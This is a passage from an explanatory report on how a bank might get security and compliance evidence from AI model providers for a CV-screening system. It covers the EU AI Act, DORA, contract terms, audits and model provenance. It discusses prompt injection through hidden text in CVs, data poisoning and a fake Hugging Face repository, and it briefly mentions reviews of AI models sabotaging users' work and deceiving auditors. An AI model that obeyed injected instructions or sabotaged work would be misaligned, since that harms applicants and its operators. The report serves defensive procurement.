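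| How should builders defend against attacks? | Answered | Answered | Absent |
| Where did the training data come from? | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Which other models did the developer use to make this one? | Answered | Absent | Answered |
| How long does the developer keep customers' data, and how does it delete them? | Partly | Answered | Absent |
| How does the developer handle flaws and incidents after release? | Partly | Partly | Absent |
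| How do customers learn of changes? | Answered | Answered | Partly |

Some of these scores overstate the companies' transparency. For training data, OpenAI met one of the 12 indicators on how it acquired the data and none of the five on what the data contained. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI described its acquisition methods by quoting its system card, which lists public information from the internet, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. OpenAI received no point for this description, presumably because it would fit almost any large language model.

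Anthropic lost the point on data retention because it left unclear how a customer's request for deletion affects the data used to train current and future models. DeepSeek's missing disclosure on the same question would not matter to the bank if the bank ran the model on its own servers, because DeepSeek would never receive the CVs. DeepSeek kept a change log but published no protocol for versions. Wan and colleagues name five other companies that also lacked one, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among them.

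DeepSeek disclosed which models it had used to make R1, so a customer can check those models for backdoors as well. OpenAI did not disclose this information for o3.

The comparison has a large gap because none of the 100 indicators specifically concerns prompt injection. A company could earn the point on safeguards by showing that its model refuses to explain how to make a weapon. The bank therefore can't conclude from "answered" in the fourth row that Anthropic or OpenAI published how often hidden instructions succeed, let alone how often they succeed against a system with access to a mailbox.

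All the marks also describe models from 2025, and the bank would be buying a newer one. It should use the current system card to answer the ten questions itself, along with three more: how often did injected instructions succeed, over how many attempts, and with which safeguards switched on? The bank would need the last two answers to interpret an attack success rate.

Newer documents won't necessarily help. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety and security practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Both focus mainly on catastrophic or systemic risk, so a document written to match them will tend to do the same.

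### What model cards on Hugging Face say about the AI Act

The bank would probably find candidate B on Hugging Face, where a model's owner can describe it on a page called a model card. The AI Act gives many owners a reason to write more on that page than they used to. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) examines whether owners are writing more.

The researchers collected all the public repositories they could for models, datasets and demonstration apps created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The repositories contained more than 4.2 million cards, a million discussions and 73 million commits (recorded changes to a repository). They searched these for the Act's name and number, and two people classified every match by hand. More than half of the matches were false, many of them because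 the abbreviation "AIA" is also the international code for the Arosi language.

The researchers were left with 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits. About one model card in 2,000 mentioned the Act, and 94% of those 1,012 model cards contained a short statement that the model complied or that somebody, often the user, was responsible for compliance. According to one card, users in the EU acknowledge that EU rules, including the Act, apply to their use of the model. The researchers concluded that such statements focus on who is responsible and contain little about how anyone achieved compliance.

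If candidate B's card had a sentence like that, the bank would learn nothing about the model, only that its owner knew about the Act and chose to mention it while passing the work on to others.

The small number of mentions doesn't prove that owners are breaking the law. The search would have missed any card that contains everything the Act requires but doesn't name it. Many models on the site are too small or too specialised to count as general-purpose, and others are exempt because they are open-source. Companies may also handle legal matters outside the card.

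The open-source explanation has a weakness, though. An owner needs a suitable licence to claim the exemption, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form. About a third of the models in their own data had no model card. For some of these models, the bank couldn't work out whether the developer owed it the Annex XII information.

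Some owners had misread the rules. One argued that its model was not general-purpose because training took less than 10^23 operations, the Commission's indicative threshold, which the owner wrongly attributed to the Act. Even if the owner was right about the model, a bank that used it to rank job applicants would still be running a high-risk system.

The bank shouldn't count on other users to catch such mistakes. In fifteen discussions, users accused a repository of breaking the Act, but one person had started ten of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three. Another discussion had useful news for customers, as the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image models, announced that they were retiring them, partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements. A downloaded copy would keep working, but the bank could no longer expect its developer to fix problems.

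### Summaries of training data

Even exempt open-source providers must publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's July 2025 template for these summaries has sections on public datasets, private datasets, material collected from websites, users' data, synthetic data, and how the provider processed the data. For candidate B, the summary might be the only legally required document with any information about where a planted example could have entered the training data.

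In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a way to grade these documents. They drew on research into software documentation to choose six qualities: clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and ease of comprehension. They wrote 242 specific checks. Of these, 46 concern data collected from websites, which would interest the bank most because anyone can put up a website. Another 30 concern the document as a whole, including whether people can find it.

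The researchers found only five summaries to grade by 12 January 2026, after what they describe as an exhaustive search. Many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared but had not published a summary.

The date partly explains this, because fines were more than six months away and providers of older models had until August 2027 to comply. But the duty had applied to new models for five months, and the Commission reportedly sent information requests in August 2026 partly because summaries were missing.

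The bank can therefore fairly ask a provider why a new model has no summary, though even a complete summary would help only a little with security. The template is mainly meant to help authors, artists and people whose data a provider used enforce their rights. Its section on processing covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, so a provider could complete every field without saying whether it had looked for poisoned data.

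### The evidence a recruitment system needs from its model's provider

Italian researchers and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo studied almost exactly the invented bank's problem in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). They considered a system that screens applicants using a third party's general-purpose model without further training. They turned the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into questions for developers, then looked at where the answers would have to come from.

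Their system extracts facts from each CV, converts them into lists of numbers that a computer can compare, scores the match with the job description, and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. An error in extraction carries through to the later steps. If the model misreads a degree, the score will be wrong even if the scoring works perfectly, and the recruiter may never see the applicant.

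The paper bases its questions on Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. The table applies those articles to the invented bank and divides the evidence according to an assessment of the bank's case.

| Requirement | Evidence the bank can produce | Evidence only the model's provider holds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Harms that could occur in its own recruitment | Weaknesses found in the provider's tests and by other customers |
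| Data governance (Article 10) | Origin and quality of its test CVs | How the provider selected and cleaned the training data and checked them for bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Design of the CV system | How the provider designed and trained the model |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | A log of every CV, score and invitation | For a hosted model, which exact version and filters produced each answer |
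| Transparency (Article 13) | Instructions for recruiters | Known conditions in which the model's answers become unreliable |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Recruiters' training, workload and power to overrule the system | Very little |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Tests of the finished system | What the provider did to prevent and detect poisoning |

Candidate B would give the bank one more piece of information, since the bank would know exactly which file it was running. The developer would still hold all the information about training. Punzi and colleagues make a similar distinction between closed models, which are hard to understand because companies keep them secret, and open models, which anyone can inspect but whose workings are still too hard to interpret.

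This could affect an individual applicant. Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain decisions made with a high-risk system a right to a meaningful explanation from the organisation that used it. If a woman with ten years' experience is ranked 4,000th, rejected, and asks why, the bank can show her the CV it processed and the score. It can also prompt the model to generate reasons, but these may have little to do with how the model produced the score. If the provider knew that the model undervalued careers with gaps and did not disclose this, the bank would unknowingly give her a wrong explanation.

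The bank can reduce its dependence on the provider by giving the model less to do. According to the paper, older matching methods, which count and weight shared keywords, are comparatively transparent but poor at recognising meaning. The bank could use the model to extract qualifications from each CV, then score them with a keyword method. It could then explain every score from its own records. The rankings would be worse, because the method might not match "payroll specialist" with "salary administrator", although they describe the same work.

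Intesa Sanpaolo would gain if providers had to tell their customers more, so it has an interest in the argument. The paper also describes an abstract system and does not measure how much information any provider refused to give. But the dependence follows from the duties the Act places on whoever builds a high-risk system.

### Why providers withhold information

Companies in the Index often admitted that they were withholding information. Amazon did so for 33 of the 100 indicators and Google for 30. Anthropic said that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary and that keeping it secret protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property.

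Many of these reasons are objections to publishing, but the bank would be content with confidential disclosure, in which a provider shows a customer the information under a contract that forbids passing it on. The strength of each reason therefore depends on whether it also applies to confidential disclosure.

**Trade secrets.** Google argued that competitors could reconstruct its approach from figures for computing power, combined with the model's size, architecture and a summary of its data. That is plausible, and a confidentiality agreement might not fully reassure Google, since a large bank may also be a customer of its competitors. But the bank has no use for those figures. It wants to know how often attacks succeed, how long the provider keeps its data and when the model will change, and a rival could not build a model from any of that. IBM disclosed even the cost of one of its models,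 about $10 million, of which $4 million went on data processing. This shows that some companies can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although the model was small, so IBM had less to lose than Google would.

**Help to attackers.** Google also cited the risk of data poisoning as a reason not to describe its training data. An attacker who knows which websites a company collects data from knows where to plant malicious data. Confidentiality reduces this risk, but less so as more people receive the information, as is also true of full test reports.

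Providers already share such material with one another. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Information Sharing* describes how it handles information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and data poisoning. This shows that providers can write such information down and hand it over under agreed rules. Sending working attacks to everyone may still be unsafe, because thousands of customers can't keep a secret as well as a handful of large companies can.

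The same companies have discussed security when it suited them. Anthropic and Google both disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think a company can disclose this in the detail they require with little or no loss of security.

**Cost.** Confidential disclosure is no cheaper than public disclosure and may cost more, because the provider has to negotiate agreements and answer each customer separately. This is a serious objection for a small developer that gives its model away, but a much weaker one for a large provider that has already run the tests and could send every customer the same two pages. The Index gave companies four weeks to answer 100 questions, with up to two more weeks on request, and seven companies managed it. AI21 Labs, a start-up, scored 66, while several far richer companies scored half that or less.

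**Liability** may be the strongest reason for withholding information, though companies rarely state it. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting a risk could make a company easier to sue when the risk does harm, and that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. A confidentiality agreement offers limited protection, because a court can order a company to produce confidential documents. A provider that told the bank about a weakness would also create proof that it knew about the weakness.

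A warning can also protect the provider. If hidden instructions succeed in 3% of attempts and the provider says nothing, the bank can argue after an incident that it was misled. If the provider discloses the figure and the bank connects the model to a mailbox anyway, much of the blame moves to the bank. The bank could offer during negotiations to confirm in the contract that it received the warning, which would give the provider's lawyers a reason to allow disclosure.

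## Obtaining what the provider has not published

A provider may tell a customer in confidence what it refuses to publish, so the bank should ask before assuming it can't get an answer. The easiest material to get is what the provider already sends to other business customers. Questionnaires and contract negotiations take longer. A request based on the AI Act needs careful drafting, and a complaint to the Commission could damage relations with a supplier the bank still depends on.

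### Certificates and audit reports

Large technology suppliers usually offer one or more of a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An outside assessor issues each of these, so they are better evidence than the provider's own word, but only on the subjects they cover.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls, meaning the procedures and technical measures that protect its service and its customers' data. The report always covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the exceptions. The bank should ask for Type 2 and read the exceptions first.

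An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate means that a company has a management system for information security. The company identifies its risks, decides how to treat them, assigns responsibility and reviews the results. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same idea to the way a company develops or uses AI. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that publishes security standards, says in *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* that such a certificate demonstrates only that the management system exists. The CSA has a reason to point out this gap because it offers its own list of controls to fill it, but the description is accurate.

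The scope of a certificate or audit report matters more than the fact that the provider has one. An ISO certificate states its scope, and a separate "statement of applicability" lists the controls the company applies and those it has excluded. If the scope covers a provider's chat product but not its API, the certificate is irrelevant to candidate A. A SOC 2 report describes the system the accountant examined. It may leave out the cloud company whose machines run the model, and the bank then needs that company's report too. The SOC 2 report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as guarding their access keys.

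None of the three shows that a model resists prompt injection. The assessor checks that a company has suitable procedures and follows them. A provider could test each model with hidden instructions, record that 10% of the instructions worked, have a manager accept the risk, and still pass. The documents are more useful on leakage, because the assessors examine controls over who can read stored prompts.

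Some newer schemes are more relevant. HITRUST, an American certification organisation, lists prompt injection and data poisoning among the topics of its AI security certification. An assessor working from that list would presumably examine how a company defends against prompt injection, but the bank would still have to ask how often such attacks succeed.

The CSA's STAR for AI programme lists its results in a public registry, where the bank can look up a provider without contacting it. The bank should check the provider's level, because Level 1 is a self-assessment, while Level 2 requires an independent one. A Level 1 provider can add a badge by having software validate its answers. The CSA calls this a "Level 1 certification", although no outside auditor takes part.

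### Questions that demand evidence

The self-assessment is a completed questionnaire, which the bank can also send out itself. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes the questionnaire as the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), to accompany its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security measures for AI services. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the matrix contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains, and the questionnaire has 320 questions. A new domain on model security has 13 controls, covering model integrity, weight protection and the security of models in use. The matrix distinguishes model providers from cloud companies, application providers and customers, so the bank can identify the controls that candidate A's provider should operate. The CSA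 also publishes a mapping to the AI Act.

The weakness of such questionnaires is their yes-or-no phrasing. The CSA's example of a question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and few suppliers will answer no. The questionnaire has a section for justification and evidence, and the bank should treat an answer without an entry there as blank. P-SSCRM, a framework for risks in software supply chains, uses open questions instead. Its *P.2.6 Confirm Integrity of AI model data* includes "How do you track the provenance of your AI models and data?", which makes it harder for a supplier to hide that it doesn't track provenance.

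The bank could rewrite the questions that matter for the CV system like this:

| Question that invites "yes" | Question that demands evidence |
|---|---|
| Do you test your models for prompt injection? | In your latest test of this version, how many hidden instructions did you try, how many worked, and which safeguards were on? |
| Do you protect training data from poisoning? | Which checks did you run on text collected from websites, and what did you remove as a result? |
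| Do you restrict staff access to customer data? | Which test in your SOC 2 report covers access to stored prompts, and did the auditor note exceptions? |
| Do you tell customers about changes? | Please send the last three change notices for this model, with the date each change took effect. |

A provider with thousands of customers won't answer 320 questions for each of them. At ten minutes an answer, one questionnaire would take more than 50 hours. The bank will learn more by reading any completed questionnaire in the registry and then sending ten questions of its own. The answers will still be unverified, but a precise false statement is riskier for the provider than a vague one, especially if the bank attaches the answers to the contract.

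### What banking law puts in the contract

A European bank has an advantage over most customers when it negotiates with a provider. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has applied since 17 January 2025 and specifies what financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers must contain. The provider can't dismiss these clauses as one customer's preferences, because no bank in the EU may lawfully buy the service without them.

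Article 30 sets minimum terms for all such contracts and adds further terms when the service supports a "critical or important function". It requires the parties to set out their rights and obligations in one written document that includes the service levels (Advisera, *Article 30*).

| Subject | Every technology service | Additional, for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| The service | A full description, and the countries where the supplier runs it and handles data, with advance notice of a move | Precise performance targets |
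| Incidents | Help with an incident related to the service, free or at a price agreed beforehand | Notice of developments that could materially affect the service |
| Data | Protection, and return in a usable format if the supplier fails or the contract ends | |
| Inspection | Cooperation with the bank's supervisors | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit by the bank or someone it appoints, and participation in the bank's simulated attacks |
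| Leaving | Termination rights and minimum notice periods | An exit plan with an adequate transition period |

The right-hand column contains most of what the bank would like, but it applies only to critical or important functions, and the CV system probably doesn't support one. A function is critical or important if its failure would materially harm the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with financial regulation. If the CV system stopped for a week, it would only delay hiring by a week. DORA therefore probably gives the bank no audit right, although the same provider might have to grant one to a bank that used the same model to detect fraud.

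DORA also concerns the service more than the model. The provider could replace candidate A with a version that obeys hidden instructions twice as often and still meet every service level, and the basic clauses would not require it to tell the bank. Bird & Bird's *DORA some insights on contractual clauses in agreements between financial entities* explains that the bank stays fully responsible for its own compliance, regardless of the contract's terms.

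Some suppliers publish a ready-made supplement for financial customers, such as the *DORA Addendum* from BIT, a Dutch internet company that doesn't sell AI models. The bank should ask candidate A's provider, or the reseller if it buys through one, for an equivalent. A reseller's addendum may not bind the model's provider, so the bank also needs to know what the provider has promised the reseller.

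### How standard terms compare

Published terms fall far short of this standard. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI products. Their assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants read each set, and Newman and Sawicki settled any differences between the readings.

| Term | Share of the 86 products |
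|---|---|
| Provider excludes or limits warranties | 97.7% |
| Provider alone may change the terms without the user's agreement | 88.4% |
| User must compensate the provider for certain claims and losses | 87.2% |
| User gives up claims for negligence | 84.9% |
| Written terms cancel earlier promises and statements | 67.4% |
| Terms can change without meaningful notice | 54.7% |

Because of the clause cancelling earlier promises, even a careful buyer can lose assurances it obtained in writing. If the provider's sales team writes in an e-mail that the provider never keeps prompts for more than 30 days, and the contract then includes a clause making it the complete agreement, American courts will generally enforce the contract and disregard the e-mail. The same could happen to every answer in a questionnaire, so the bank should attach the answers it relies on to the contract and have the contract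 state that they are part of it.

The sample is mostly popular web products. Newman and Sawicki left out cloud platforms such as AWS and Microsoft Azure, as well as products that rely heavily on private contracts. A bank negotiating for API access would probably get better terms, but it could still start from terms like these, since the provider writes the first draft.

Contracts between businesses look somewhat better, but worse than those for ordinary online software. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares the two using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. Among AI vendors, 92% claimed rights to use customers' data beyond what the service needed, against 63% in the wider market. Only 17% warranted that their product would match its documentation, against 42% for online software, and 17% promised to comply with all applicable laws, against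 36%. Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts, and "AI vendors" includes companies that build on other people's models, so the figures are only a rough guide to what candidate A's provider would offer.

Without this warranty, the bank may have no contractual claim if the provider's documentation is wrong, for example if it states that the model ignores instructions in documents and the model doesn't. Even if the bank has a valid claim, a liability cap limits how much it can recover, and 88% of the AI vendors had one. Suppose the bank pays €20,000 a year and the cap equals one year's fees. If the provider leaked the details of all 50,000 applicants and the leak cost €10 per person, the bank would lose €500,000 and recover at most €20,000. Customers can sometimes get a higher cap by buying a more expensive enterprise plan, according to IAPP's *Contracting around AI*.

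### Clauses worth negotiating

Business Law Today (2024) advises companies that spend a material amount on AI to seek terms in their own favour "as much as practicable and commercially reasonable". The bank is unlikely to get every term it asks for, so it should decide beforehand how it will respond to each refusal.

| Subject | What to ask for | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours of an incident affecting the bank's data, and prompt notice of a new attack that works on the version it uses | Monitor the system's output more closely and follow public security reports |
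| Model changes | At least 30 days' notice of a new version or a change to filters, with the old version available meanwhile | Run a fixed set of test CVs every day and compare the rankings |
| Retention and reuse | A maximum storage period, no training on the bank's data, and a list of who may read it | Remove names, addresses and salaries before sending a CV |
| Permission to test | Written consent to send attack prompts from named accounts | Agree on limited tests, or choose another model |
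| Audit | Full copies of outside assessors' reports, and a chance to question the provider's security staff | Keep the system in a lower tier by removing its mailbox |

The clause that permits testing is easy to overlook, but it is the one clause the bank shouldn't give up, because it can't meet the requirements of tier 2 or 3 without attack tests. A usage policy may forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and a provider that watches for misuse could mistake the bank's security team for attackers and close its account.

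Most customers would get more from a competent assessor's full report than from a right to inspect the provider in person, and the provider would find the report easier to share. A team from the bank could visit a data centre and learn nothing about how the model treats white text.

### A request under the Code of Practice

If the provider won't put the information in a contract, the bank can ask for it under the Code of Practice, as long as the provider has signed the Transparency chapter. Measure 1.2 in the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to answer a downstream provider's request within 14 days of receiving it, "save for exceptional circumstances", which the chapter doesn't define.

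The duty covers only information necessary for a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, as far as they matter for the planned system, and for the bank's compliance with the Act. Because the text joins these purposes with "and", a strict reader could require the information to serve both. As under Article 53, trade secrets remain protected. The bank should therefore explain why it needs each item and leave out anything that doesn't concern the model or the Act, such as prices. It should use the contract to settle how long the provider keeps CVs, because that question arises mainly under data protection law.

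The bank should also read the completed Model Documentation Form before writing to the provider. The form, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani), has a field for additional assets that the provider makes available, such as evaluation code. If candidate A's provider has released such code, the bank could rerun some tests itself and shorten its request.

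The letter would name the exact version of candidate A and state that the bank intends to build it into a system for ranking job applicants, a high-risk use under the Act. It would promise confidentiality and ask for the following:

| Item | Legal need |
|---|---|
| 1. The share of attempts in which instructions hidden in a document took effect, with the number of attempts and the safeguards in use | Article 53(1)(b), because this is a limitation of the model; Article 15, on resistance to manipulated inputs |
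| 2. The same figures for attempts to make the model misuse a connected tool, such as e-mail | Article 9, which requires the bank to identify foreseeable risks; Article 15 |
| 3. A summary of what the provider did to prevent and detect poisoned training data | Article 15, which covers poisoning that the bank can't test for |
| 4. Known conditions in which the model misreads documents or ranks unreliably, including languages and page layouts | Article 13, under which the bank must describe the system's limits in its instructions for use |
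| 5. Results of tests for different treatment of people by sex, age or ethnic origin | Article 9, on risks to fundamental rights |
| 6. How to tell which version and which filters produced an answer | Articles 11 and 12, on technical documentation and logs |
| 7. Serious incidents and weaknesses already known for this version, and how the provider will report later ones | Article 73, on reporting serious incidents to the authorities |

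Item 5 is based on Article 9 rather than the more obvious choice, Article 10 on data governance, because Article 10 mostly concerns companies that train models. For a company that does not train models, Article 10's detailed rules apply only to test data.

Item 7 follows from a duty described in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), under which providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The bank can't report a failure properly if only the model's provider knows the cause. The promise of future notices is the weakest part of the request because Measure 1.2 covers existing information better than ongoing updates. The bank should therefore also seek that promise in the contract.

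The letter should say that percentages and short summaries would be enough and that the bank doesn't want working attacks, which removes the provider's best reason for refusing. It should also ask for a separate reason for each item refused. If the provider declines item 1 as a trade secret, that implies the figure exists. If it answers "not tested", the bank should assume the worst and run the tests itself.

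Providers will probably resist items 4 and 6 the least, because these resemble ordinary product support. Items 1 to 3 depend on the disputed reading of "good understanding".

### A complaint to the Commission

A signatory that misses the 14-day limit has broken its commitment under the Code, but the Code is voluntary, so the delay alone doesn't breach the Act. If the provider has also failed to provide what Article 53 requires, the bank can complain through a channel the Commission opened two days before its enforcement powers began (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

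Article 89(2) of the Act gives downstream providers the right to lodge a complaint alleging a breach of Articles 53 to 55. The complainant must explain why it qualifies, which is a small difficulty for the bank while it is still choosing a model. Under Article 53, model providers owe information even to companies that only intend to integrate a model, but the complaints page refers to providers of a system "built on" one. A bank that has built a working pilot with candidate A would therefore have a safer claim than one that has only read the marketing material.

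According to *Article 89 monitoring actions*, a complaint must at least name the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the bank believes the provider broke them. The bank can add anything else it considers relevant, including evidence it gathered itself. It fills in a form in any official EU language, signs it and sends it by e-mail. The request letter and the provider's reply would be natural attachments.

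The complaint can't be anonymous, though the Commission promises to treat it confidentially. It promises to issue a reference number, examine the information and tell complainants if their case is ineligible or outside its remit. It sets no deadline and doesn't promise to obtain the missing documents for the complainant. The bank also has to choose the right form, because the separate tool described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* doesn't cover breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

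The Commission's page doesn't list any complaints or outcomes, so the bank can't rely on a complaint as a remedy. A complaint makes most sense when the breach is clear, for instance if a provider has ignored two written requests for the basic Annex XII facts. A refusal to share attack success rates would be a harder case, since the Commission would first have to decide that Article 53 covers them. That decision would help every downstream provider in Europe, so several of them may have reason to coordinate, but the bank would probably have to choose its model long before the Commission decided.

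### When the provider has made no promise or owes nothing

The routes disappear at different points, depending on who made the model and how.

| Provider | Contract | 14-day rule | Annex XII information | Article 89(2) complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells an API and signed the chapter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sells an API but didn't sign | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights, outside the exemption, didn't sign | Usually just a licence | No | Yes | Yes |
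| Open weights, exempt | Usually just a licence | No | No | Only on remaining duties, such as the training summary |

If a provider hasn't signed, the bank can send it the same letter, citing Article 53 alone. The bank loses only the deadline, and can set a reasonable one itself.

Whether candidate B is exempt depends on which restrictions its licence contains. As Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains, the Commission's guidelines allow an open-source licence to include specific safety terms that reasonably limit uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A licence that bans building weapons might therefore keep the exemption, but a ban on all commercial use would remove it. The guidelines don't define the boundary between permitted and disqualifying restrictions, so the bank's lawyers may not be able to determine whether candidate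 B is exempt.

It is also uncertain who is responsible for a model that another party has fine-tuned. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible if the change is too small to create a new model, even though the provider may know nothing about the change. There appears to be an exception when the party that fine-tuned the model puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. If the bank prefers a version of candidate B sold this way, it should send its request to that party, which is also the only one likely to know the answers.

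If the provider is exempt and the bank has no contract with it, the bank can ask for information but can't require a reply. It can post questions on the model's public page, where other users may have raised the same problem. The developer may answer because good answers attract users, but it has usually disclaimed all liability in the licence.

The bank can pay a third party to take on some of the responsibility. A cloud company that hosts candidate B would be a technology supplier under DORA and would have to accept the basic clauses on incidents, data and termination. It could also promise to keep a given version running. But it would know no more than the bank about how the developer trained the model, and the bank would give up part of the control that made open weights attractive.

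### Independent audits of providers

An outside auditor with access to the provider's internal records could answer many of these questions once for all customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of the companies that develop the most capable models, and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor sees and how much it has to take on trust.

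| Level | Typical length and estimated cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions through an API, with safety filters on and off, plus some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, or concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internals, test logs, incident records and staff from several teams | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud |
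| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including weights, training data and decisions as managers make them | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are loose. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026, and thought the higher levels possible in 2027 at the earliest. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

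For the bank, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor accepts many of the provider's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the provider's tests and confirms that customers receive the model it examined. If candidate A's provider claimed that hidden instructions worked in 1% of attempts, an AAL-2 auditor could rerun that test and detect whether the provider had selected favourable results. The bank could count this towards the outside evidence that tier 3 requires.

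The bank is unlikely to spend $600,000 to examine a model for one recruitment tool, but if 1,000 business customers shared the audit, each would pay $600. The provider would also have to answer only one team's questions instead of a thousand questionnaires, and it could show that team material it would never send to a customer.

When the paper appeared, practice fell well short of its proposal. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and did only one-off assessments. Brundage and colleagues accept as one of the first examples of AAL-1 a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage their users' work. The review is informative about sabotage but does not cover CVs.

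The proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. An injected instruction could fall under several of these headings, but even with greater access, auditors wouldn't have to test one in documents like the bank's.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead. An auditor might study a company's flagship model while the bank buys a cheaper variant, or the provider might loosen a filter a week after the report. A model that behaved well in a chat window might not do so once the bank connects it to a mailbox. The paper therefore recommends continuous monitoring, and separate assessments of each high-risk use alongside audits.

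Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or insure against their failures, which would gain business if audits became common. The paper nevertheless openly acknowledges that the main danger to auditors' independence is that the audited company usually pays them. It cites Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, as a warning against auditors depending on a few large clients. If the bank receives an audit report on candidate A, it should look for the version audited, the date, the auditor's level of access, who paid for the audit, and which statements the auditor accepted without checking.

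The proposal barely covers candidate B, because it is designed for closed models. Any competent laboratory can already test open weights, and the bank could hire one or share the cost with other users. The laboratory would have deeper access to the model than an AAL-1 auditor, but no access to the developer's training records or staff unless the developer cooperated.

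## Checking that the model is the one intended and has not been altered

The evidence the bank has gathered so far about each candidate describes one version of one model, and it no longer applies if the bank runs something else under the same name. Someone may have altered or imitated candidate B's files before the bank downloads them. The bank never receives candidate A's files, so it has to judge from the model's answers whether the host is running the model it sells.

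### Finding the real publisher and fixing the version

Almost anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so a familiar name on a page doesn't show who uploaded the model. In spring 2026, a repository (a shared folder with a change history) called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on the site. Its owners imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal data in text, and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. Windows users who followed the instructions installed a program that stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the fake reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. The attackers may have inflated those numbers, so the bank has good reason to ignore download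 counts.

Imitation can also deceive a company's own employees. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered an unverified organisation account in a real company's name. Employees found the account and joined it, believing it was official.

The bank should therefore start from the developer's website and follow its link to the repository, instead of searching Hugging Face by name. It should compare the account name letter by letter. The genuine Privacy Filter is at openai/privacy-filter. The fake used a copied description, so reading the description would not have exposed it.

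A correct model name can later lead to the wrong files. The security site Hive Security lists namespace hijacking among five ways of attacking model repositories. If a developer deletes or renames its account, someone else may be able to register the old name. Any program that fetches the model by that name would then download the new account holder's files, even though nobody at the bank had changed anything.

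The bank can prevent this by fixing the version. Each commit on Hugging Face has its own identifier. A program that requests a model by name alone gets the newest files, while one that specifies a commit gets the same files every time or an error. The bank should download one commit, store the files on its own servers and have the CV system load them from there. Later changes to the repository then can't affect the system, but the bank has to watch for corrections and decide when to adopt them.

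### What a hash and a signature prove

To check that its copy is exact, the bank computes the file's hash and compares it with the one the developer published. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a hash of 64 characters. Changing a single number among the model's billions produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash, so if the two hashes match, the bank has the developer's file.

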